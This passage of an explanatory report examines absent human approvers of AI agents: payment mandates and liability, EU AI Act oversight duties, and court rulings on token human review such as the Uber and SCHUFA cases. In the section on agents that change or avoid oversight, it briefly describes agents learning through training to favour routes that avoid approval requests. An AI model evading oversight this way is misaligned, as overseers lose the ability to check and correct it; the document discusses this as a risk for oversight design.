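| The shopper bought another coat on Wednesday | No | The mandate is still valid unless the shopper cancels it |

A limit can also block a purchase the payer wanted. With the delivery charge, the coat comes to 107 dollars, which many shoppers would happily pay for a coat that usually costs 140 before delivery. The Wednesday purchase relies on a stale approval, as in the manager's case, but here the payer knows about the change and only has to remember the mandate.

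A budget wouldn't necessarily prevent double payment either, because it counts only what the agent has spent under the same mandate. If the manager's shop had used such a budget to cap refunds at 480 dollars, the colleague's 120 dollars would not have counted towards the cap.

Developers can add new kinds of limit, but they have to define exactly how software should evaluate them. "Good refund terms", for example, might become "at least 14 days to return the coat for a full refund". A merchant who is unsure what the shopper wants, perhaps because the mandate doesn't name a specific product, can also require the shopper to confirm. This could catch an order for the wrong size, but the purchase would again have to wait for the absent shopper.

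### What a mandate proves in a dispute

If the shopper complains, AP2 lets the parties combine the two mandates with their receipts. A reviewer recalculates the fingerprint of the shop's order and confirms that both mandates and both receipts match. This can establish that the agent bought this coat from this shop within these limits. AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep the records or who wins the dispute, and it doesn't yet give banks an automatic way to fetch the Checkout Mandate from the shop.

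The mandates are much weaker evidence of what the shopper wanted. The agent writes their contents after working out the task, and AP2 doesn't specify how it should do this. If the shopper asked for a medium and the agent left out the size, the signed mandate would support the shop, and the shopper would need the original conversation to show what went wrong. The repeat-back step should catch the omission, but only if the shopper reads the text closely enough to notice it.

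The open mandate may not carry the shopper's own signature either, because AP2 also accepts open mandates signed by an agent provider on a trusted list. The key in AP2's sample open mandate is labelled as a provider's. A mandate signed this way proves that the provider vouched for the shopper's consent, which is less convincing if the dispute is about the provider's own agent.

Verifiable Intent, a related framework from Mastercard and Google, links the user to a cryptographic key, often through their own device. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, describes it as the evidence layer for agent payments. It would help prove who consented, but it can't recover a size that nobody recorded.

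### Who pays for the wrong coat

Suppose the agent buys a large for 95 dollars and stays within every limit. In the United States, the bank's duty to refund the payment depends first on whether it was unauthorised. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that a consumer who gives adequate notice typically loses at most 50 dollars on an unauthorised credit card payment and 500 dollars on a debit card payment. If the bank refunds the customer, it can try to recover the money through a chargeback, which passes the cost to the shop's bank and usually on to the shop under the card network's rules. The shop can contest the chargeback by proving that the customer authorised the payment.

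A signed mandate is proof that the shopper authorized the purchase. It protects shops from customers who falsely deny a purchase, but it also makes it harder for shoppers to recover their money when an agent misreads their request. A chargeback for goods that differ from the order would probably fail, because the shop sent what the agent ordered.

The law is less clear when an agent exceeds its limits. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers. If a consumer gives someone the means of access to an account, it doesn't treat that person's transfers as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop allowing them. The official commentary applies this even when the person exceeds their authority. Software isn't a person, but a court might apply the rule to the company behind it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that courts have yet to apply the ordinary law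 of agency to autonomous AI systems.

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss | How settled this is |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card details | The bank or the shop, beyond the consumer's share | Settled |
| The shop sent a different coat from the one ordered | The shop | Settled |
| The agent paid 150 dollars despite the cap | Whoever failed to check the mandate, or possibly the shopper | Unsettled |
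| The agent stayed within the limits but ordered the wrong size | The shopper, unless the shop or the agent's provider agrees to pay | Largely untested |

Another possible remedy is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted. It lets an individual cancel the effect of a mistake made while dealing with a seller's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly after learning of it, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right by contract.

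The usual example is someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page. The duty to report a mistake starts only when the shopper learns of it, which helps a shopper who was absent. But the Act refers to an error "made by the individual", and here the shopper's own agent chose the size. The shop may also have shown the agent a page for correcting the order, which the shopper never saw. It is unsettled whether the shopper keeps the right in either case. A company buying through an agent couldn't use it, since it covers only individuals.

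Lawmakers are still debating who should bear the loss. At a congressional hearing on 2 December, the payments company FIS argued that the existing rules of whichever payment system the agent uses should determine this, according to PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026). Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework covering delegated authority and accountability, as PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that eBay has already restricted certain agents, while the payment processor Worldpay has changed its fraud and chargeback practices to allow them.

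If an agent buys the wrong size, an ordinary right of return may help the payer more than any of these payment rules. EU consumers can generally return goods bought online within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the postage. US shoppers usually depend on the shop's policy.

### When to authorise a purchase in advance

Advance authority lets the shopper decide on Monday evening, with time to think, and then forget about the coat. If the sale had ended at 18:00 on Thursday, an approval at 19:30 would have come too late. A mandate also makes people state limits, whereas most of the standing rules in Yan's experiment said "ask". But the shopper has to anticipate what could go wrong, and few people think about return policies before they choose a shop.

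How much this matters depends on whether they can undo the purchase. Suppose the shopper would otherwise pay 140 dollars later. A correct purchase at 95 saves 45 dollars. A wrong coat that they can't return costs 95, while one that they can return costs perhaps 10 in postage. If p is the chance that the agent buys the wrong coat, buying without asking is worthwhile on average when

45 × (1 − p) > cost of a wrong coat × p

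The value of p has to be below 32% if the coat can't be returned, but can be as high as 81% if it can. The calculation uses invented prices and ignores the inconvenience of posting the coat back, but an absent shopper would probably gain more from a limit on return terms than from a lower price cap.

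## What the EU AI Act requires of a remote overseer

Under payment law, the main question is whether the right person authorised a transaction. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further for some AI systems, requiring companies to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The article doesn't apply yet, and it won't cover the agent that handles the shop's refunds.

### Which agents the Act covers

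The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents, so they are subject to the same rules as other AI systems. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas that include education, employment and law enforcement.

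*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents by what they do. Under the Act, an agent that answers customers and pays refunds mainly has to meet transparency rules, such as telling customers they are dealing with AI, unless the company connects it to decisions about credit or insurance. An agent that screens CVs and ranks job candidates is high-risk. The two agents may run on much the same software and send the same kind of request to the same manager.

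Many agents can do almost any kind of office work, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether this makes the agents high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the answer depends on how the provider, the company that supplies the system, presents it. The Commission would treat an agent as high-risk if the provider markets it as suitable for everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. If the provider does exclude recruitment and the shop uses the agent for it anyway, the shop may take on the provider's obligations.

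These rules were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* marks no amendments to the article's wording, so the Omnibus changed only its application date.

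### An approval step doesn't remove high-risk status

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a company can't avoid the high-risk rules by having a person approve whatever its agent proposes. Classification depends on what the system is for, and an approver doesn't change that. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk status, so it can't be grounds for avoiding that status.

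In one of the Commission's examples, a tool ranks job candidates for recruiters, who can review and override the rankings. The tool is still high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. In another example, a tool produces risk scores from background checks. Human review is "formally part of the process", but in practice the scores heavily influence which candidates advance. The Commission evidently expects some reviewers to do little more than confirm the software's suggestions.

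The Act exempts systems that do only minor work, such as converting CVs to a standard format, and the amount of human involvement can help show that a task is minor. But no exemption applies if the system profiles people, for example by predicting how well they would do a job. A provider also can't avoid the rules by splitting the work among several agents that each do something harmless, because the Commission would assess the linked agents as one system.

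These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, but none had appeared by early December.

The Commission also plans separate guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements. For now, its closest description of good review concerns an exemption for software that compares people's completed decisions with earlier ones. Before anyone changes a decision because of such software, a person must do a "meaningful and comprehensive" review of both the factors behind the original decision and the software's result. An approver who saw only a name and a recommendation couldn't do this. However, the passage doesn't interpret Article 14, and the Commission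 may choose a different standard for that article.

### Article 14 applied to job applicants

Suppose the shop is hiring a warehouse supervisor and has an agent screen 200 applications. At 14:00 the agent asks the manager to approve rejection emails to 150 applicants. At 16:10 one of these applicants sends a forklift licence that was missing from the application. At 19:30 the manager opens the request on a train and approves all 150 rejections.

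| Provision | What people must be able to do | The manager's position at 19:30 |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | Oversee the system effectively "during the period in which they are in use" | The agent ranked the applicants hours ago, with nobody watching |
| 14(4)(a) | Understand its limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | The phone lists the 150 rejections but not the 50 applicants who went through |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | The manager may have had training or may see a warning |
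| 14(4)(c) | Interpret its output correctly | A score of 62 means little without the criteria behind it |
| 14(4)(d) | Disregard, override or reverse its output | The manager can refuse the whole batch, but two buttons don't let them save one applicant |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The agent has already paused |

Article 14 mostly places duties on the provider, and it concerns what the system enables people to do. A provider could supply every tool in the table and the manager could still approve the batch in ten seconds, although spending two minutes on each rejection would take five hours.

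Article 14(2) may partly close this gap, because it requires oversight to reduce risks under "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as normal use. After the experiments in which people approved most of the dangerous commands, a provider would have trouble arguing that nobody could foresee people approving commands without reading them. Whether careless approval legally counts as misuse is untested.

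The clause on automation bias requires only that the provider enable people to remain aware of the bias, but a tired manager can know about it and still give in to it.

The power to reverse in Article 14(4)(d) covers the system's output, which here includes the ranking. Until the shop fills the job, correcting the ranking could put the applicant with the forklift licence back under consideration. Afterwards the manager could still correct the score, but this would not help the applicant. A late approver can therefore still have the power to reverse an output when using it no longer helps anyone.

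A "safe state" is also harder to define for hiring than for a machine. As with a half-finished refund, a safe stop would have to leave the records and the emails consistent. An agent waiting for approval is arguably already in a safe state, provided the wait does no harm. A five-hour wait probably wouldn't matter to most applicants, but after two weeks the best ones may have taken other jobs.

### What the business itself has to do

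The shop is the deployer, the business that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Omnibus relaxed a more general duty to promote AI literacy among staff, but Lewis Silkin notes that deployers of high-risk systems must still meet this stricter duty on oversight.

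A manager who is good at judging refunds may know little about fair hiring or the mistakes that screening software makes, so the shop couldn't simply add job applications to the same queue. The Act doesn't define "support", but it would be reasonable to include enough time and information to do the job, in which case having a manager review a batch of 150 names on a phone is hard to defend.

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use. Article 26 leaves them free to organise their own staff, but only to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. If the instructions require someone to be available within ten minutes whenever the agent is running, a manager who answers after five hours doesn't comply, even if they read the request carefully. If the instructions don't mention response times, the deployer has to judge what is appropriate.

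The shop must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed poses a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. These duties fall on the business, so a colleague can carry them out while the manager is away. The shop must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system.

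### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14(5) sets a stricter check for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This doesn't apply to police, migration, border control or asylum work where EU or national law deems the check disproportionate.

A second reviewer helps most when the two make different mistakes. As a rough illustration, suppose each catches 13.6% of errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands. If their mistakes are independent, both miss an error about 75% of the time (0.864 × 0.864), so together they catch about 25%. Two managers who read the same misleading summary on their phones would tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. The rule doesn't apply to hiring, but a business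 could adopt it voluntarily for its most serious decisions.

### Can an absent approver satisfy Article 14?

No court has ruled on this, and a ruling on Article 14 is unlikely for some time because the article doesn't apply until December 2027. The text supports arguments on both sides.

The EU AI Act does not require the overseer to be in the room, follow the session or answer within a set time. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and holding a rejection email until the evening does little harm. Even Article 14(5), which sets an especially strict check for biometric identification, specifies only how many people must separately confirm a match and what competence, training and authority they need. It doesn't specify where they must be or how quickly they must answer.

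*Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, leaves room for the overseer's absence because it requires "human presence at some point in the process". In one example, a system proposes how much aid a family should receive, and an official validates each amount before the family gets it. AESIA notes that the task doesn't require an immediate decision. This is close to asynchronous approval, although the official can also check the amount against the family's economic and social information.

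The clauses on monitoring and stopping are harder to meet when the approver is absent. They require someone who learns of a problem in time to act, and an absent approver learns nothing between requests. Suppose the agent wrongly marks down every applicant with a gap in their employment. Each rejection could look reasonable on its own, and only someone who compared the rejected applicants with the successful ones would see the pattern. The proportionality requirement can also make absence harder to justify, because an agent that does more between pauses is more autonomous and so needs more oversight.

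The argument that the approver can be absent is convincing when the agent can't affect anyone until the approver answers and the wait does no harm. It is much weaker when the agent ranks people, contacts them or changes records between approvals, as a recruitment agent usually would. Article 14 refers to "natural persons" in the plural, so the shop can divide the work. The manager could decide on rejections in the evening, while a colleague on duty checks the agent's results across all the applicants and can stop it. The absent manager would then provide part of the oversight that Article 14 requires, but relying on the manager for all of it would be risky.

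Even a system that meets Article 14 may fall short under data protection law, which has its own test for decisions about people.

### Agents that change or avoid oversight

Agents can be difficult to oversee even when the approver is present. Nannini and colleagues, whose paper is commentary and has no legal force, identify two problems that particularly affect absent approvers.

Behavioural drift is a change in an agent's behaviour while it is in use, for example as it builds up a memory of past tasks. A manager who learned the agent's limits in March may have an outdated understanding of them by October. The paper concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift. It is also unclear when ordinary adaptation becomes what the Act calls a "substantial modification", which can bring new obligations.

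Under the draft guidelines, high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Older agents may not keep this exemption for long because companies often replace the model inside them, but neither the Commission nor a court has said whether replacing the model counts as a significant design change.

Agents may also learn to evade oversight through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success. If approval requests slow an agent down, training could favour routes that don't need approval, and the manager on the train would see only the requests the agent still sent.

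Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing everything the agent can do, the systems and data it can reach and the people it can affect. They also advise implementing limits on the agent's privileges outside the model. For the shop, such a list might show that the agent can change an applicant's status in the database without asking anyone. In that case, the manager would be approving emails to applicants the agent had already rejected in the database.

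### A missing standard and a Spanish guide

Companies would normally look to a technical standard for details such as how quickly an overseer should be able to respond. For human oversight, that standard will be prEN 18229-1, which also covers logging and transparency. Once the EU publishes a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a high-risk system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers.

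The European standards bodies have missed two deadlines for the set of standards that includes prEN 18229-1. By October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. Nannini and colleagues worked from the January 2026 drafts, but confidentiality rules let them describe only the scope of prEN 18229-1, so outsiders can't yet tell whether it covers approvers who answer late. Their paper also cites a report by The Future Society, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

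AESIA's guide offers more practical detail, though it isn't binding either. AESIA wrote it in December 2025 and plans to revise it to reflect the Omnibus. For high-risk uses, the guide usually recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect, even when there are many actions. It advises against relying on later review because harm to people's rights may be hard to undo. Whether review happens before or after an action, someone must be able to deactivate the system immediately.

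This favours an approver over a reviewer who reads a list the next day, but it also rules out approving 150 rejections with one tap, as the manager did. Validating each rejection properly would take the five hours, so the shop would have to assign more people or have the agent reject fewer applicants.

AESIA also recommends recording what the system proposed and what the person did. Comparing the two shows how often people change the agent's proposals, but not how carefully they check the ones they leave unchanged.

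The guide suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people do check them. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to spot the mistake, mark it and enter the correct dose. The deployer runs such tests before launch and later as training, then analyses how people responded.

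AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a deliberate error in a live system could cause a real one. That is more cautious than some researchers' proposal to plant errors among real requests. The caution makes sense for insulin, and also for hiring, where an invented applicant in the live queue could take an interview slot from a real one. But people who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual, and a test at a desk is weak evidence of how someone reads requests on a phone.

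The guide allows tests at any time, as long as the test environment has realistic cases. The shop could connect the manager's approval app to a separate copy of the hiring system and, on an ordinary afternoon, send a batch of invented applicants with one well-qualified person among the rejections. If the manager approved the whole batch from the train, the test would reveal a failure of oversight that a classroom exercise might have missed, without costing a real applicant a job.

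## When courts and privacy regulators count a human decision as meaningful

European data protection law already has a test for token human review, and it applies whether or not the AI Act classes a system as high-risk. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts important decisions about people that a business bases solely on automated processing. The restriction doesn't apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. This gives companies a good reason to add an approver, so courts and regulators have had to work out when an approver's involvement is meaningful.

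An ordinary refund would rarely be important enough for Article 22 to apply, but an agent can also ask for approval to end someone's work. Suppose the shop delivers through self-employed couriers who get their jobs from its app. At 14:00 the agent concludes that a courier has been stealing parcels and asks the manager to close the courier's account. At 16:10 a customer writes that the latest missing parcel had been with a neighbour. At 19:30 the manager approves the closure from a train, and the courier loses most of their income.

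### Article 22 and the token gesture

*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) breaks Article 22 into four conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based on automated data processing, it must be based solely on that processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The courier's case would depend on whether the decision met the "solely" condition.

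A fully automated decision is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person it affects, authorised by law, or made with that person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A reviewer who reopens the courier's case the next morning could satisfy that duty. But the closure falls outside Article 22 only if a reviewer takes part in the decision before it takes effect.

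The European regulators' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (Article 29 Working Party, 2017, revised 2018) reject a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR and warn companies against "fabricating human involvement". Under a literal reading, a bank could arguably avoid the article by having an employee refuse a loan because an algorithm recommended refusal. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), explains that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A "token gesture" doesn't count. Companies should also record how far people take part and at what stage.

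The guidelines leave a lot open. The Dutch regulator acknowledged in its request for comments, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), that the meaning of "meaningful human intervention" was not yet fully settled. It published its own guidance that July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the regulator expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. A manager whose phone shows only the agent's summary would find this hard.

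The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025, in a package separate from the Omnibus that amended the AI Act. The new text would list the cases in which companies may take fully automated decisions, whereas the current one gives people a right not to be subject to them. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. This would make it easier to do without an approver. But the proposal keeps the phrase "based solely on automated processing" without redefining it, so the test for token review would stay the same.

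### Uber's reviewers in Krakow

The most detailed ruling on token human review concerns four Uber drivers, based in Britain and Portugal, whose accounts the company closed for alleged fraud. Uber told them that the decision was final. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Uber said two members of its operational risk team then made the decision, under internal protocols that required them to consider other facts as well as the software's findings.

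On paper, Uber's review is a stronger check than the shop's, which has one manager and no protocol. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that two employees had to agree before they closed an account, and that in March 2021 the court found this to be meaningful human intervention on the basis of Uber's explanation. The drivers hadn't contested that explanation (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021).

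The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers on 4 April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber's evidence fell short in several ways:

- Uber didn't explain how its employees had influenced the decisions.
- It didn't make clear what qualifications or knowledge they had, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*.
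- The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side.
- The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and then decided what to do on the basis of the conversation, as WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver in person before closing the account, which the court considered enough to make real human intervention plausible. Uber's message to this driver had also described the alleged behaviour, while the other three drivers got no specifics.

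The result depended heavily on Uber's inability to show that the employees in Krakow had studied the cases carefully. They may have done so. The court didn't establish that they had clicked through the cases without reading them. The drivers' union later wrote that the court had found the review to be "nothing more than a symbolic act", which slightly overstates the finding. The narrower finding is more worrying for a company that uses remote approvers, because even careful review may not count if it leaves no evidence.

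Not every decision needs an interview. The interview persuaded the court because the court could see that a person had done something the software had not. A record showing that a reviewer had found an innocent explanation in a driver's trip history might also have persuaded it, but the court had no such record.

The drivers had sued partly to find out how the software worked. According to legal researcher Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, the court ordered the companies to disclose, at an aggregate level, the factors behind automated decisions and their relative weight. Metikoš criticises the court for requiring such disclosure only for fully automated decisions, because people may need an explanation just as much when an algorithm only assists. The limit gives companies another reason to claim that a human decided.

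Uber responded to the order by sending more information about its human review. In October 2023 the district court found that this information didn't satisfy the order and that Uber owed two drivers 584,000 euros in penalties, with another 4,000 euros accruing each day, according to the union ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*.

### A fine for decisions with no reviewer

A much larger penalty followed this year, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the fine covered events between 2018 and 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers. The issue this time was missing review rather than weak review. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention"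 when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings.

Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent removals, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The courts may reduce or cancel the fine, but the regulator holds that even a temporary suspension can be a significant decision.

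The EU's Platform Work Directive gives platform workers more direct protection. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. The people who oversee a platform's automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. If the shop's courier app counts as a labour platform, the manager's approval would be legally necessary. The directive doesn't specify how closely the manager must examine the case, so disputes about token review are likely to continue.

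### When a score is already the decision

The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) identifies this as the first Article 22 case to come before the court. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

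The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender wouldn't know enough to give one.

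The Amsterdam court examined what the reviewers did, but under SCHUFA a court can instead ask how much the outcome depends on the software. If managers nearly always close accounts when the agent recommends it, the courier could argue that the agent made the decision at 14:00 and the manager only carried it out.

That argument may fail. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, which created the gap in legal protection that worried the judges. The shop runs the agent and closes the account itself, so the courier can demand an explanation from one business. The argument would be stronger if the shop acted on a fraud score from an outside company. A high rate of agreement may also mean that the recommendations are good, just as a 97% approval rate for coding agents doesn't prove that users have stopped reading what they approve.

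SCHUFA also affects companies that rely on complying with the AI Act. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a company can meet the Act's requirements on human oversight and automation bias and still make an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The shop could train the manager well, give them every control in Article 14 of the AI Act and still lose the courier's case if the agent's recommendation determined the outcome.

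### The tests in Britain and California

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, the law has treated a decision as solely automated unless it had "meaningful human involvement". *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, uses the same definition for law enforcement. Anyone applying the general test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

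The UK has also changed its rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A UK shop could usually let the agent close the courier's account by itself, as long as the shop told the courier about the decision and let them respond, contest it and have a person review it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

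Companies may still prefer to have a person sign off, because meaningful involvement removes the duty to provide these safeguards. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points to this incentive and argues that the Act is too vague to settle when review is meaningful. It gives the example of a system that sends uncertain cases to a person for unaided judgement, while a person only rubber-stamps the confident predictions. The courier would be worse off with a rubber stamp than with an openly automated decision, since the shop could deny them the safeguards by claiming that the manager made the decision.

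On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on revised guidance about automated decision-making (ADM). The draft, in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), adds material on how to decide whether a process falls under the new rules. In May, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cited evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Under the ICO's older AI guidance, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs.

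California's privacy agency has written the most explicit definition. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. The rules don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

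| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer needs | Authority, competence and all the relevant data | "Meaningful" involvement, which the Act leaves largely undefined | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of all relevant information, and authority |
| When it applies | Since May 2018 | Since 5 February 2026 | Rules in force since 1 January 2026, with compliance for existing systems due by 1 January 2027 |
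| If the review is only a token | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies | The decision is usually lawful, but the safeguards apply | The business must give notice, explain the decision on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out |

California's definition is easier than the UK's to apply to the manager. The manager has authority and may know what the agent's fraud finding means. But the customer's 16:10 message is plainly "other relevant information", and the manager never analysed it.

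### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

The time spent on a review can become evidence even though none of these tests sets a minimum, as a dispute over the American health insurer Cigna shows. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, which compared the procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the two didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches without opening patients' files. Internal records showed that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

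PxDx matched codes against a list and, unlike an AI agent, didn't plan a task or use tools. But the doctors' position was close to an absent approver's, because they had no contact with the patient and received a finished recommendation that needed only their agreement. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, or 100 hours for 300,000 denials, but that average doesn't show how they worked. A doctor could reach it by looking at a batch of 50 claims for one minute and signing them all without reading any.

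Cigna disputed the report. It said the system covered a limited set of low-cost tests and procedures and helped doctors get paid faster. Although patients could still be billed, Cigna said nobody was refused care because the reviews took place after treatment.

In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a lawsuit brought by patients, go ahead. The patients' insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and the judge found that Cigna couldn't reasonably interpret this to let an algorithm decide. The court had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. It also doesn't set a general rule about human review, because the claim is contract-like and depends on the wording of the plans.

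Several states have since made rules for insurers:

- California has required since January 2025 that a licensed physician or another qualified health professional decide whether to refuse care as medically unnecessary, taking the patient's own history and circumstances into account.
- Texas has barred reviewers since September 2025 from using an automated system to make such a refusal, even in part.
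- Arizona has required since July 2026 that a medical director individually review such a denial and exercise independent medical judgement.

Arizona's law uses the word "individually" to prevent signing in batches. But these laws don't set a minimum review time, and state insurance law generally doesn't apply to the many employers that pay for their staff's healthcare directly.

### The courier's account at 19:30

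Courts and regulators don't use a single checklist, but they keep returning to similar evidence.

| Evidence | Where it matters | The manager's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | The allegations against Cigna | The log shows a tap at 19:30, but not when the manager opened the request |
| Information seen | The EU and California tests | The agent's summary, without the customer's message |
| Competence | The EU test and the Uber ruling | The manager knows refunds but may never have investigated a theft |
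| Power to differ | The EU and California tests | The manager can refuse, but can't easily question the courier first |
| Changed outcomes | SCHUFA and the ICO's older guidance | The shop may not know how often managers reject the agent's advice |
| Records | The Uber ruling | A verified name, device and time, with no reason for the decision |

On these facts the shop would probably struggle to show meaningful involvement. Its best evidence comes from the identity provider, which can prove that the right manager approved this closure on a particular phone, but not what the manager contributed to the decision. Uber had the same problem, since it could name its reviewers' employer and office but couldn't show what the reviewers had contributed.

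None of these tests requires the reviewer to be physically present. Uber's reviewers worked in a different country from the drivers, which the drivers' supporters emphasised, but the reported reasons for the ruling concern what the reviewers knew and did. A manager on a train who reads the delivery history, phones the courier and records why the explanation isn't convincing would have a much stronger claim to have made a meaningful decision than one at a desk who approves 50 account closures a minute.

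The delay matters because of the information test. The agent had all the relevant data at 14:00, but by the time the manager decided at 19:30, the customer's message was also available. No court seems to have ruled on a stale approval under Article 22, but "all the relevant data" most naturally means the data available when the person decides. If so, rechecking the facts before the manager answers would be a legal safeguard as well as a technical one.

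How often a reviewer changes the outcome is useful evidence only if the shop has some idea how often the agent is wrong. Suppose a manager has approved 100 closures in a row. If 5% of the agent's recommendations were mistaken, a reviewer who caught every mistake would have only a 0.6% chance of approving all 100 (0.95^100). If 1% were mistaken, the chance would be 37%, so a perfect record of agreement would prove little. The shop could estimate the error rate by having a second person investigate a random sample of closures from scratch. *Unequal Uncertainty* also recommends logging whether and why the reviewer agreed with the system, which would give a court something to examine besides the number of approvals.

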